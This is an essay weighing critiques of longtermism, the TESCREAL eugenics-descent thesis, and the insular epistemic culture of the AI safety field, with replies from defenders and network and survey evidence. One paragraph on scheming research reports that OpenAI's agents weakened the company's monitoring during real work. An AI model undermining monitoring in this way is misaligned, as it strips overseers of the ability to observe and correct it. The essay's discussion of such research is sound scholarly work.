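Bostrom's paper on the "vulnerable world" offers a more realistic case than the bomb in Germany. He considers whether only pervasive surveillance would prevent disaster if individuals could one day easily build weapons of mass destruction. Torres takes this as proof that longtermism leads to totalitarianism. Belfield disagrees with Bostrom about the facts, arguing that the greatest dangers so far have come from armies and large companies, so watching everybody would reduce the risk very little. That is a good reason to reject mass surveillance now, but it would weaken if lone individuals became able to build such weapons.

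### Disasters that humanity would survive

People who rank problems by how much of the future they threaten will give lower priority to disasters that leave some survivors. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and Cambridge's centre for research on existential risk, told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would be an existential risk only in "a runaway scenario". Torres opens the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021) with this remark, and claims that longtermism gives its adherents a "moral excuse" for minimising future atrocities.

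Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a disaster that humanity survives as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit points out that in the next sentence Bostrom suggests regarding both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad. She adds that calling one crime a genocide and another a murder doesn't mean approving of murder. Torres replies that the second sentence doesn't influence Bostrom's recommendations, and cites Bostrom's complaint that people "fritter" altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

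Torres quoted selectively here, but is right about the ranking. The better defence of longtermists is that they are deciding where the next dollar should go, not dividing up everything society spends. According to Balwit, philanthropists were giving $5–9 billion a year to work on climate change in 2021, while longtermist causes received about $200 million. Someone can think the world should spend far more on climate change and still give their own money to a smaller field.

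Crary objects to how Ord and MacAskill treat climate change in their books. Ord writes that 13 degrees of warming would be a global calamity but not an existential catastrophe, and MacAskill guesses that some people would survive 15 degrees. Crary finds it chilling to ask whether warming would kill everyone or "only" billions, especially since Indigenous and other racialised peoples already suffer most of the deaths. Ord also accepts that environmental damage could make war and other dangers more likely, and Crary sees no reason why an indirect threat should be less urgent than a direct one.

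Her last point is sound. If climate change makes a fatal war more likely, longtermists should count that as part of its risk, and Balwit agrees that it worsens other existential threats. But Ord could still rank AI higher, because he puts the direct risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in 1,000 from climate change and about one in ten from AI. These figures are guesses, so the ranking depends on his judgement.

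More broadly, Crary complains that longtermists protect the economic order that produces the dangers. When Ord and MacAskill discuss emissions, they recommend cleaner energy, geoengineering and international agreements, all of which leave that order in place. MacAskill does say that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but he then advises readers to donate to effective nonprofits, which Crary dismisses as empty rhetoric. She thinks longtermists attract rich backers by inviting them to see themselves as saviours of the world rather than as people who profit from its injustices.

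This criticism applies to particular writers and to how the movement raises money, but not to longtermism, which doesn't favour capitalism. If competition for profit makes an AI catastrophe more likely, the prospect of 10¹⁶ future lives is an excellent reason to restrain that competition. Billionaires' approval of longtermism is weak evidence that it is false, but a good reason to check whether its advocates have overlooked remedies their donors would dislike.

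Torres's example about rich and poor countries comes closer to identifying a flaw in the theory. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Nick Beckstead suggested that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more, other things being equal, because people there tend to be more innovative and productive and so do more for future generations. Balwit replies that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves and that other things are not equal, since money goes further in poor countries. As a student living on about $20,000 a year, Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to fight global poverty. He has since added a note saying that it is generally best for public health to prioritize worse-off countries.

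Torres praised the donations but objected that a theory has gone wrong if it puts the poor first only because helping them is cheap. Suppose saving a life costs $5,000 in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one. A longtermist who maximises expected value should prefer the rich country if each life saved there does more than 200 times as much for the future. Nobody can measure such effects over centuries, so whether the poor get help would depend on longtermists guessing that the ratio is below 200. A rule against ranking people by their usefulness would protect the poor better, but it would have to be added to the calculation as a separate constraint.

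Peter Singer prefers to keep the focus on poverty. He argues that if this century is decisive for humanity, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely to improve the outcome as anything else, and if it is not, the help will still have done good. Crary rejects this too, because she thinks effective altruists misunderstand poverty. Singer also overlooks work aimed at specific dangers, such as a company losing control of an AI within a few years, which more schooling in poor countries would do little to prevent.

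Donors who accept longtermist arguments have not acted on their full implications. According to Chappell, Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, directed $350 million through GiveWell in 2022. A funder convinced that a one-in-100-million reduction in risk is worth a hundred million lives would be unlikely to have spent that money on malaria and malnutrition. The spending is evidence against the charge that longtermists have abandoned living people, and suggests their largest backers don't believe the strong version of the theory.

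## The charge of eugenic descent

Torres objects to longtermism's intellectual origins as well as its calculations. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, April 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build AGI comes from values "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Eugenicists wanted to improve the human population by getting people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and others to have fewer. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws that eugenicists promoted.

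Gebru wanted to write about eugenic thought in the AGI movement, but she and Torres kept finding the same people in several movements. Torres says in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that listing every connection became unmanageable, so they coined an acronym.

| Movement | Began | Central idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds radically |
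| Extropianism | 1988 | Intelligence and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 (the word) | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people, and they should help to bring this about |
| Cosmism (modern) | 2010 | People should merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better; many members concluded that AI matters most |
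| Effective altruism | 2009 | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good |
| Longtermism | 2017 (the word) | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

### The case for a single bundle

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres describes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to control who had children, which would have taken many generations to achieve their aims. The second began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering raised the possibility of changing individuals directly. Some first-wave eugenicists had already asked why they should stop at the best possible human being if they could create something superior. Modern transhumanists combined that ambition with the second wave's technology. The Extropians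 were the first organised transhumanists, and Torres regards singularitarianism and cosmism as versions of the same creed.

The movements also share members. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

Finally, the movements share the belief that if AGI goes well, people will live forever and spread through space, and if it goes badly, everyone will die. Gebru calls this a secular religion that suits billionaires, because it requires them to save humanity but not to share their money or treat their workers better.

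From this history, Gebru and Torres reason to the present:

1. Eugenicists ranked people by intelligence and held racist, ableist, sexist and class prejudices.
2. The TESCREAL movements descend from eugenics, mainly through transhumanism.
3. The same prejudices remain widespread in these movements.
4. The movements motivate much of the race to build AGI.
5. Therefore the race produces systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its leaders talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity".

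Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. Their engineering argument, that nobody can test an AGI system properly, doesn't depend on their claim of eugenic descent.

The second, third and fourth premises each need different evidence. Historians can establish descent from old books and membership lists. Showing that prejudice persists requires knowing what members think now and how they compare with other people. The claim about motivation requires some reason to think that the AI race would have gone differently without these movements.

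### Descent

The evidence of descent is strongest for transhumanism. Torres says transhumanism is uncontroversially a form of "liberal eugenics", in which individuals choose enhancements for themselves or their children without the state imposing them.

"Eugenics" has a broad and a narrow meaning. In *Apology for an Old Email*, Bostrom says that he does not support eugenics as people commonly understand the word. He adds that bioethicists sometimes use it for letting IVF patients screen their embryos, an established practice in Britain and the United States, and that he favours wide parental choice. In the broad sense transhumanists are eugenicists, but so are many clinics and parents. The charge is serious because of the narrow sense, which involves coercion and the ranking of races, and Huxley's career alone cannot show that his successors want either. Torres answers that liberal eugenics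 would restrict freedom in practice. If most parents paid to enhance their children, the rest might feel they had no choice.

Descent is much harder to establish for effective altruism. Gebru points out that eugenicists also said they wanted to do the most good, but most reformers have said the same. Many eugenicists complained that charity and medicine kept the "unfit" alive, whereas effective altruists started by paying to save the lives of poor children, many of them in Africa. Torres has a better example in Peter Singer, who defended infanticide for some disabled babies in the 1985 book *Should the Baby Live?* Singer argued from the welfare of the child and family, not from the quality of the population, though disabled people have good reason to find his conclusion threatening. Effective altruists also shared offices with Bostrom's institute, but this shows only an association with transhumanists,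 which is a weaker link than descent.

### Present attitudes

According to Globaia's digest of the paper, Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by "intelligence", and others in which members worried that the media would call them neo-eugenicists.

Bostrom wrote the most notorious message. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him as writing in 1996 that "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He then used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear the sentence. The thread was about offensive styles of communication, and Bostrom says he apologised within 24 hours.

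In January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive, Bostrom published the message himself with a new apology. He called the message disgusting and said that it "does not accurately represent my views, then or now". He blamed unequal access to education, food and health care for some disparities in cognitive capacity, and listed charities he had supported that fight this inequality. He took no position on whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying that it was not his field and he would leave the debate to others. Oxford investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere.

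Effective altruists disagreed about the apology. A commenter in *Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the apology suggested that Bostrom might still hold the old views to some degree. Another, who is Nigerian and lives in Britain, wrote in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* that the episode had slightly raised their opinion of him, because he had not pretended to hold more acceptable views. Bostrom repudiated the message but did not say that the claim about intelligence was false, and both readers evidently thought he had left the question of genetic differences open on purpose.

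Gebru and Torres also cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others. Early eugenicists had the same fear. Bostrom did not treat the risk as urgent, because IQ scores had been rising and he expected genetic engineering to arrive before any decline mattered. Other leading figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes may partly explain racial gaps in IQ.

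Their most telling example is PELTIV, short for "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", a score the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people. Cremer, the internal critic, reported that candidates lost points for an IQ of 100 and could gain them only above 120. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 91% of people fall below 120. The Centre gave low scores to people working on poverty or climate change and the highest to those working on AI.

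Torres says that once you start looking for such attitudes, "they sort of pop up everywhere". That is a weak test, because someone looking for offensive remarks will collect only those. If 10,000 people belonged to these movements and 1% of them held racist views about intelligence, a diligent reader could name 100 such people, even if these views were equally common among other academics and engineers. A survey comparing members with similar outsiders would be much better evidence. But a founder's words matter more than an ordinary member's, and the PELTIV trial was more than one person's stray remark.

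Prejudice among AGI's advocates also does not explain every discriminatory system. For example, people with no eugenic beliefs could have made the mistake behind the health algorithm that Obermeyer's team studied.

### Influence on the race

There is a good case for influence through individual people. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, is a transhumanist and the leading modern cosmist. He wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru read his early book on the subject and was surprised by how direct the link was. She also includes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in the bundle. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting "many of us interested in AGI" and called him critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

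This shows that singularitarians and rationalists helped to start the leading laboratories, perhaps years before anyone else would have, but not that anything inherited from eugenics motivated them. People may want to build AGI because they are curious or hope to cure diseases, and investors may simply expect to make money. Gebru herself says that Hinton and Bengio, whose research made current systems possible, were outside the bundle for decades, and Torres remembers that it was hard to interest them in superintelligence.

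The ambition is also older than the modern movements. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer project on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru sees eugenicist undertones in the field from that time on. If she is right, the problem is how AI researchers in general think about intelligence, and the seven movements matter less than the acronym suggests.

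### Brennan's reply

In 2024, the rationalist writer Ozy Brennan published the best-known rebuttal in Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. The rebuttal responds to Torres's articles and does not discuss the eugenics genealogy, so it mainly replies to the idea of a bundle.

Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks people who delay it are responsible for deaths. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that the near future will be very strange, and that intelligent life can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in voting and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

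Brennan objects that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a debate with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has similarly said that he has never met a cosmist. If a label covers both people who would ban AGI and people who would build it as fast as possible, it does little to predict what someone will do.

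Torres answers that accelerationists and doomers belong to the same family, and that family disputes can be vicious. Both camps want people to become digital and colonise space, and they differ mostly over whether AGI will kill everyone first. This grouping is a reasonable way to classify visions of the far future, but it is less useful for explaining the race to build AGI, because those in the group who want to stop the race share the same vision as those running it.

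Brennan also denies that the movements are dangerous. Torres relies heavily on the movements' thought experiments, but moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant cases, and Brennan finds little evidence that anyone has acted on these. Much of what Torres objects to, such as fundraising, advising governments and coaching people to speak to journalists, is what any social movement does. Brennan adds that Torres has a utopia too. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to control nature, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. This is a fair question for Torres, but it doesn't address Gebru's proposal of narrow, testable systems.

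### A reply from the left

The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in June 2023, before the paper was published, in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They call the theory a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which is "technoprogressive", meaning it wants democratic governments to regulate enhancement technologies and make them available to everyone. An Extropian who wants free markets to decide who gets a longer life fundamentally disagrees with that programme.

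Hughes and Sennesh are right that transhumanism has progressive strands. In 1929, nearly three decades before Huxley's essay, the communist J. D. Bernal imagined people with mechanical bodies. Huxley also co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi racial science. A history that traces an idea to only one of its sources exaggerates that source's importance. But progressive politics did not rule out support for eugenics, since socialists such as Sidney Webb supported it too.

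"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for Gebru and Torres's theory, since they allege no secret plan and work from published writings and open affiliations. But like conspiracy theories, it can easily accommodate contrary evidence. If two members agree, that counts as evidence that they belong to one movement, and if they attack each other, that counts as a dispute within it. Gebru and Torres could answer this objection by saying in advance what sort of disagreement would put somebody outside the bundle.

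### When ancestry matters

Defenders of the seven movements can also object that the argument commits the genetic fallacy of judging a belief true or false merely by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other chemists tested the idea and confirmed it.

The origin of a belief is relevant when it explains why people hold the belief without good reasons. If a community would have believed something just as readily had it been false, its members' belief is no evidence that it is true. People can also use a suspicious origin to decide where to look for mistakes.

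Regression, a statistical method, is a case where an idea's link to eugenics matters little. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, developed it while studying inheritance. He found that when parents were 3 inches taller than average, their children were on average about 2 inches taller. Anyone can repeat the measurement, and doctors now use regression to find out which treatments work. Its history is still a useful warning about misuse. Galton's follower Karl Pearson, another founder of modern statistics, concluded in a 1925 study he co-wrote that Jewish immigrant children in London were on average somewhat inferior to native ones, physically and mentally. The study was flawed because of what he measured and what he assumed about it, rather than because of the algebra.

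A claim about human worth, such as the claim that an intelligent person's life matters more than another's, is different because no measurement could confirm it. Many of the people who promoted this claim in the past ranked themselves at the top and benefited from the ranking. If its present believers have no independent argument for it, that history is a good reason to give it up.

PELTIV falls between these cases. It was meant to measure how useful people would be, and an employer who tests applicants need not think that those who fail matter less. The Centre could have checked whether IQ helped predict people's contributions beyond what their past achievements already showed. Without such a check, its staff had little basis for penalising someone of average intelligence, and an inherited reverence for IQ is a plausible explanation for the penalty. IQ testing also has a mixed history. Alfred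 Binet designed the first practical intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help, and American eugenicists later adapted it to label people "feeble-minded".

The same test separates two ideas about AI that Gebru and Torres group together. Some accelerationists think it would be good for more intelligent machines to replace humanity. On an early website, their movement, effective accelerationism, declared "no affinity for biological humans". That view depends on treating intelligence as the measure of worth, so its resemblance to eugenics is a serious objection to it. The warning that people may lose control of advanced AI involves no claim about whose life is worth more. It could be mistaken, but people can judge it by how AI systems behave, regardless of what Extropians wrote to each other in 1996.

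Gebru also wonders whether scientists like Bengio now give such warnings because they want to feel important. By the same rule, her suggestion would discredit the warnings only if Bengio lacked good reasons for them.

### The label since 2024

Some of the people the term describes have applied it to themselves, either jokingly or with pride. Torres recounts in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile read "TESCREAList" for a while in 2023. Writers have since used the term for subjects far from AGI, such as the marketing of psychedelic drugs and Donald Trump's second presidency. The 2026 documentary *Ghost in the Machine* also covers the theory.

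The religious part of the theory has probably spread furthest. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, compares the quarrels between doomers and accelerationists to quarrels between sects. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) cites Torres's view that atheists invented a secular religion to give their lives meaning. Brennan had already replied that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so.

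Torres now includes effective accelerationism in the bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym, and in a forthcoming encyclopedia entry links the bundle to every leading AI company. Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing against the term in late 2025, in an episode of the left-wing podcast Bungacast, *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

Lazar has criticized the theory, although he too wants AI safety researchers to pay far more attention to power and institutions. He told Religion News Service that it is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. He also said that scholars have seldom engaged with it seriously because its authors use social media to attack anyone who disagrees with them. Torres replied that the concept is still new, that more people are using it, and that some anger is justified because the movement is dangerous and often racist.

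Brennan told the same reporter that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar, adding, "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But Brennan thinks it dishonest to lump Andreessen and the rationalists together. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make them immortal.

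## A closed research community

Gebru and Torres published their TESCREAL paper in a special issue of the journal First Monday. The same issue contained "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues who worked with her at Princeton. Torres mostly asks where the ideas behind AI safety came from, while Ahmed studies the forums, job boards and prizes that spread them now. Critics who share her concerns argue roughly like this:

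1. People in AI safety mostly learn from, hire and judge one another.
2. A group like that tends to overlook objections that its members don't share.
3. Companies and governments rely on its judgements about AI.
4. Therefore they rely on judgements that have had too little outside criticism.

A closed community's judgements can still be right. People in AI safety expected AI to improve quickly, and by late 2026 events had supported them better than the critics who called this fantasy. But being right about the pace of progress doesn't mean they are right about how to respond to it.

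### How the community works

An epistemic culture is the shared habits by which a community decides what counts as knowledge and who counts as an expert. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina popularized the term in a 1999 book comparing particle physics and molecular biology. Every science has such a culture, so having one is not a fault in itself.

In an interview on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says her team began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. They then studied 80,000 Hours, web forums and the books that newcomers read, such as *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice*. Most of the people they found had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some came from philosophy and physics. Ahmed thought most of her interviewees were earnest, and not all of them called themselves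 effective altruists. Since 2019 she had been meeting people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community.

An abstract from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy lists the four parts of the culture the team analysed: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

Career advisers and organisers recruit people who already care about the risks of advanced AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the number of people working full time on these risks grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, largely because others set out to recruit and train them. 80,000 Hours tells readers who want to do this recruiting that "dedication to the cause is critical."

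Recruitment of this kind makes agreement within the field hard to interpret. If 1,000 students read the case for AI risk and only the 200 who accept it apply for fellowships, a later survey of the field will find almost everyone worried, even though most of the students rejected the argument. Climate science also attracts people who think its subject matters, but outsiders can check its temperature records, whereas they have fewer ways to check a judgement about machines that nobody has built yet.

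Forums can narrow opinion further by controlling who takes part. Many alignment researchers post their findings on LessWrong before, or instead of, submitting them to a journal. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, explains how people join the more selective AI Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment for a living must gain "significant trust" from existing members, which they can do by posting good work on LessWrong. Anyone can read the discussions, which the article praises as detailed and quick.

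**Forecasting.** Forecasters who read the same blogs and each other's estimates are likely to make the same mistakes. If their errors have an average correlation of ρ and are otherwise similar in size, the average of n forecasts is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

equivalent independent forecasts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, 100 forecasters are equivalent to 100 independent ones when ρ is 0, about 9 when it is 0.1, and only 2 when it is 0.5. A policymaker who hears that 100 experts have put the risk at 10% may therefore have learned little more than two people's opinions. However, outsiders can check a dated forecast more easily than a general warning, because it can turn out to be plainly wrong.

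Much of the research reaches readers without peer review, and Ahmed says that people quickly build on one another's findings. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), her team's study shows a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, with a risk of "monoculture". A popular topic can then attract more researchers than it deserves. Transformer's example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a model do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to the topic keep reinventing existing methods because they ignore mainstream conferences.

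Transformer also cites a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach language to apes. The paper warns that scheming research comes from a small, overlapping set of authors who know each other well and worry about rogue AI, and that they may read too much into what a model does. OpenAI's agents have since weakened the company's monitoring during real work, so misbehaviour is not confined to contrived tests. Those incidents don't show that the interpretations in every earlier paper were correct.

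**Prize competitions.** Funders can use prizes to draw attention to the questions they care about. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin* describes the FTX Future Fund's offer of up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities on three propositions. Two were about when AGI would arrive, and the third was that humanity would lose control of AGI and go extinct or forfeit much of its future if AGI arrived by 2070. Open Philanthropy held a similar contest after FTX collapsed and awarded $225,000 to six entries, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists first prizes of $50,000.

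These contests rewarded some kinds of disagreement, since an entrant could win by persuading the funder that it had overestimated the danger. But the funders chose the questions, and Bender, who denies that "artificial intelligence" is a coherent category, could hardly offer a probability that AGI will exist by 2043.

Ahmed and colleagues argue convincingly that these four activities reinforce one another. Someone can read the books, get career advice, join a forum and win a prize without having to persuade a sceptic. But they studied only AI safety, so they cannot say whether it is more closed than other fields.

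### Who writes with whom

Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller compare AI safety with AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set. Of the collaborations they counted, 83.1% were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers.

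Network researchers call this share homophily. Chance alone would produce a good deal of it. Among the authors who had published in only one of the two fields, 55% worked on safety and 45% on ethics. If they picked co-authors at random, the share of links within a camp would be

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51, or 51%.

About half the authors had published in both fields. If they count as a third group, the figure expected by chance is 38%. The observed figure is well above both, so the separation is not due to chance.

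Safety researchers' tendency to work with each other is probably weaker than the figures suggest, because Roytburg and Miller labelled authors using the same papers that link them. If two people write two safety papers together, those papers help to label both as safety authors and also count as evidence that safety authors work with each other. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this cannot correct the problem because shuffling also breaks the connection between people's labels and their papers.

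The study also doesn't show that safety is more closed than ethics. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, compared with 68.2% for ethics. But safety researchers make up 55% of the two groups combined, and a larger group has more internal links by chance. Random pairing would give about 38% for safety and 29% for ethics, so ethics exceeds chance by slightly more. When Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared authors, instead of linking the authors, ethics again looked more closed, at 61.6% compared with 46.5% for safety.

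They also counted how many pairs of researchers were linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. Such chains linked 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, fewer than the 21.5% expected if the field labels were shuffled. Within ethics, such chains linked only 15.0% of pairs, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics colleague.

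Their best-known finding, as stated in the abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The figures in the results, however, are for authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains between the fields. With the field labels shuffled, the figure is still 86.4%. A few prolific people link the whole network and would connect almost any two groups within it, so the finding reveals little about safety and ethics in particular.

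Separation is also poor evidence that either field is mistaken, since specialists in any discipline write mostly with one another. It does harm when researchers in one field need knowledge from the other, as with the toxicity filters that silence some Black users. The network study also left out preprints, company reports and the forums that Ahmed's team studied, so it cannot show how closed the community is in the places where much of its debate happens.

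### Missing methods and missing people

A community can also narrow its views by preferring certain kinds of evidence. In an August 2026 study, Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research with human subjects, such as interviews, experiments and fieldwork. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others. Compared with researchers who study AI in its social setting, they also saw less advantage in human-subject methods over alternatives like automated tests.

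The main obstacles were practical. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of funding at 2.3, and a preference for not doing such research at 1.3. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. This difference in cost could lead researchers to use a narrow set of methods even if nobody looked down on the alternatives.

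Some people looked down on research into human and social questions. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would think she was doing "woman" research. A doctoral student planned to slip social questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research to their adviser. One technical researcher thought the safety community was probably prejudiced against work from traditional universities.

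Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, so they probably reached people unusually open to other disciplines. They also analysed the two fields as one. Their results are therefore better evidence of a divide between technical and social researchers than of a fault specific to AI safety.

Critics also object to the community's demographics. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that white men at elite universities and in Silicon Valley had devised almost all of the TESCREAL vision of the future. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that white and Asian English-speaking men dominate AI research in general, and cites scholars who think this leads researchers to neglect problems in India and other non-Western countries. If so, AI safety shares this weakness with the discipline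 it draws on. Bo and colleagues' mixed sample was no more global, with 91% of respondents in North America or Europe. Recruiting more people from AI research as it stands would therefore do little to fix the problem, though these similarities don't excuse a field that claims to protect all of humanity.

### Why the field grew outside universities

Defenders answer that AI safety researchers built their own institutions because universities would not accept them. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models at Harvard, compared their reaction to people's suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reported that the field still had no conference of its own and relied on workshops at larger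 events.

Speed is another reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he considers a very long time at the frontier of AI. People who expect AGI within two years don't want to spend months writing for reviewers. Hiring acquaintances also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

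These are good explanations of how the community became closed, but the argument about universities has weakened. Saphra now calls safety a "super hot topic" among students. Some of the other reasons were never very good. Krueger wrote in 2023 that he had asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, and one of their three answers was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

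The field's critics have done something similar for similar reasons. Jenna Burrell, who edited the First Monday issue with Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that she gathered papers about power in AI that were having trouble getting published, and that the contributors then reviewed each other's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative about the AI community. In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three scholars describe feeling alienated among computational AI researchers and finding a friendlier group, where one of them led a discussion of Gebru and Torres's paper. They remember people listening, leaving time to reflect and responding to what others had shared.

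Both sides had reason to think that established reviewers were unfair to them, and a small sympathetic group can help a new idea survive long enough for its supporters to develop it. Later, the idea needs readers who would be glad to find a mistake in it. This is as true of the papers by Ahmed's team and by Gebru and Torres as it is of any LessWrong post. AI safety's insularity matters more now because the field has much more money and influence.

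Defenders can also say the community is no longer small. By 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers at the leading conferences. *A genealogy of AI safety* maps about 115 organisations, including government bodies, and 17 lines of research. An author who submits to a large machine-learning conference may well have reviewers who have never read Bostrom.

Ahmed interprets the same growth differently. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that philanthropists who favour AI safety pay for journalists to work in major newsrooms, and that about a fifth of the people on *TIME*'s recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the field. Outsiders may mistake the field's views for a consensus among AI experts. Whether the field has become more open as it has grown depends on whether newcomers ever change its conclusions or only learn to repeat them.

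Growth has also brought few independent sources of money. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians into the field, names four grantmakers: Coefficient Giving, two other private funders and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

### Paying for criticism

Effective altruists often point out that they ask for criticism and pay for it. In 2022 they held a contest with cash prizes for the best critiques of their movement. Another example is *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, in which a team in an organised challenge looked for faults in an essay by one of the movement's most influential figures and posted its conclusions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Few movements do this, and it counts against the idea that members simply defer to their leaders.

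*Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* draws on personal experience to defend those leaders. Its author used to wonder whether effective altruists had adopted some of their main ideas because they were catchy rather than true. After joining Forethought, a research organisation, and getting to know some of the leaders, the author was increasingly impressed by how they made decisions. This testimony is useful, but it will not persuade anyone who suspects that people in the community trust each other too easily.

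Cremer replies that deep criticism is risky for people who depend on the same few funders. It is fairly safe to tell a funder that its forecast is off by ten years, but riskier to say that it has too much power or has funded the wrong kind of research from the start. Suppose a researcher has a three-year, $300,000 grant and thinks that publishing a harsh critique would raise the chance of losing the next one by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is $60,000, which is more than a $50,000 first prize, even if the researcher were certain to win it. This can deter the researcher even if the funder has never punished anyone, as long as the researcher believes that it might.

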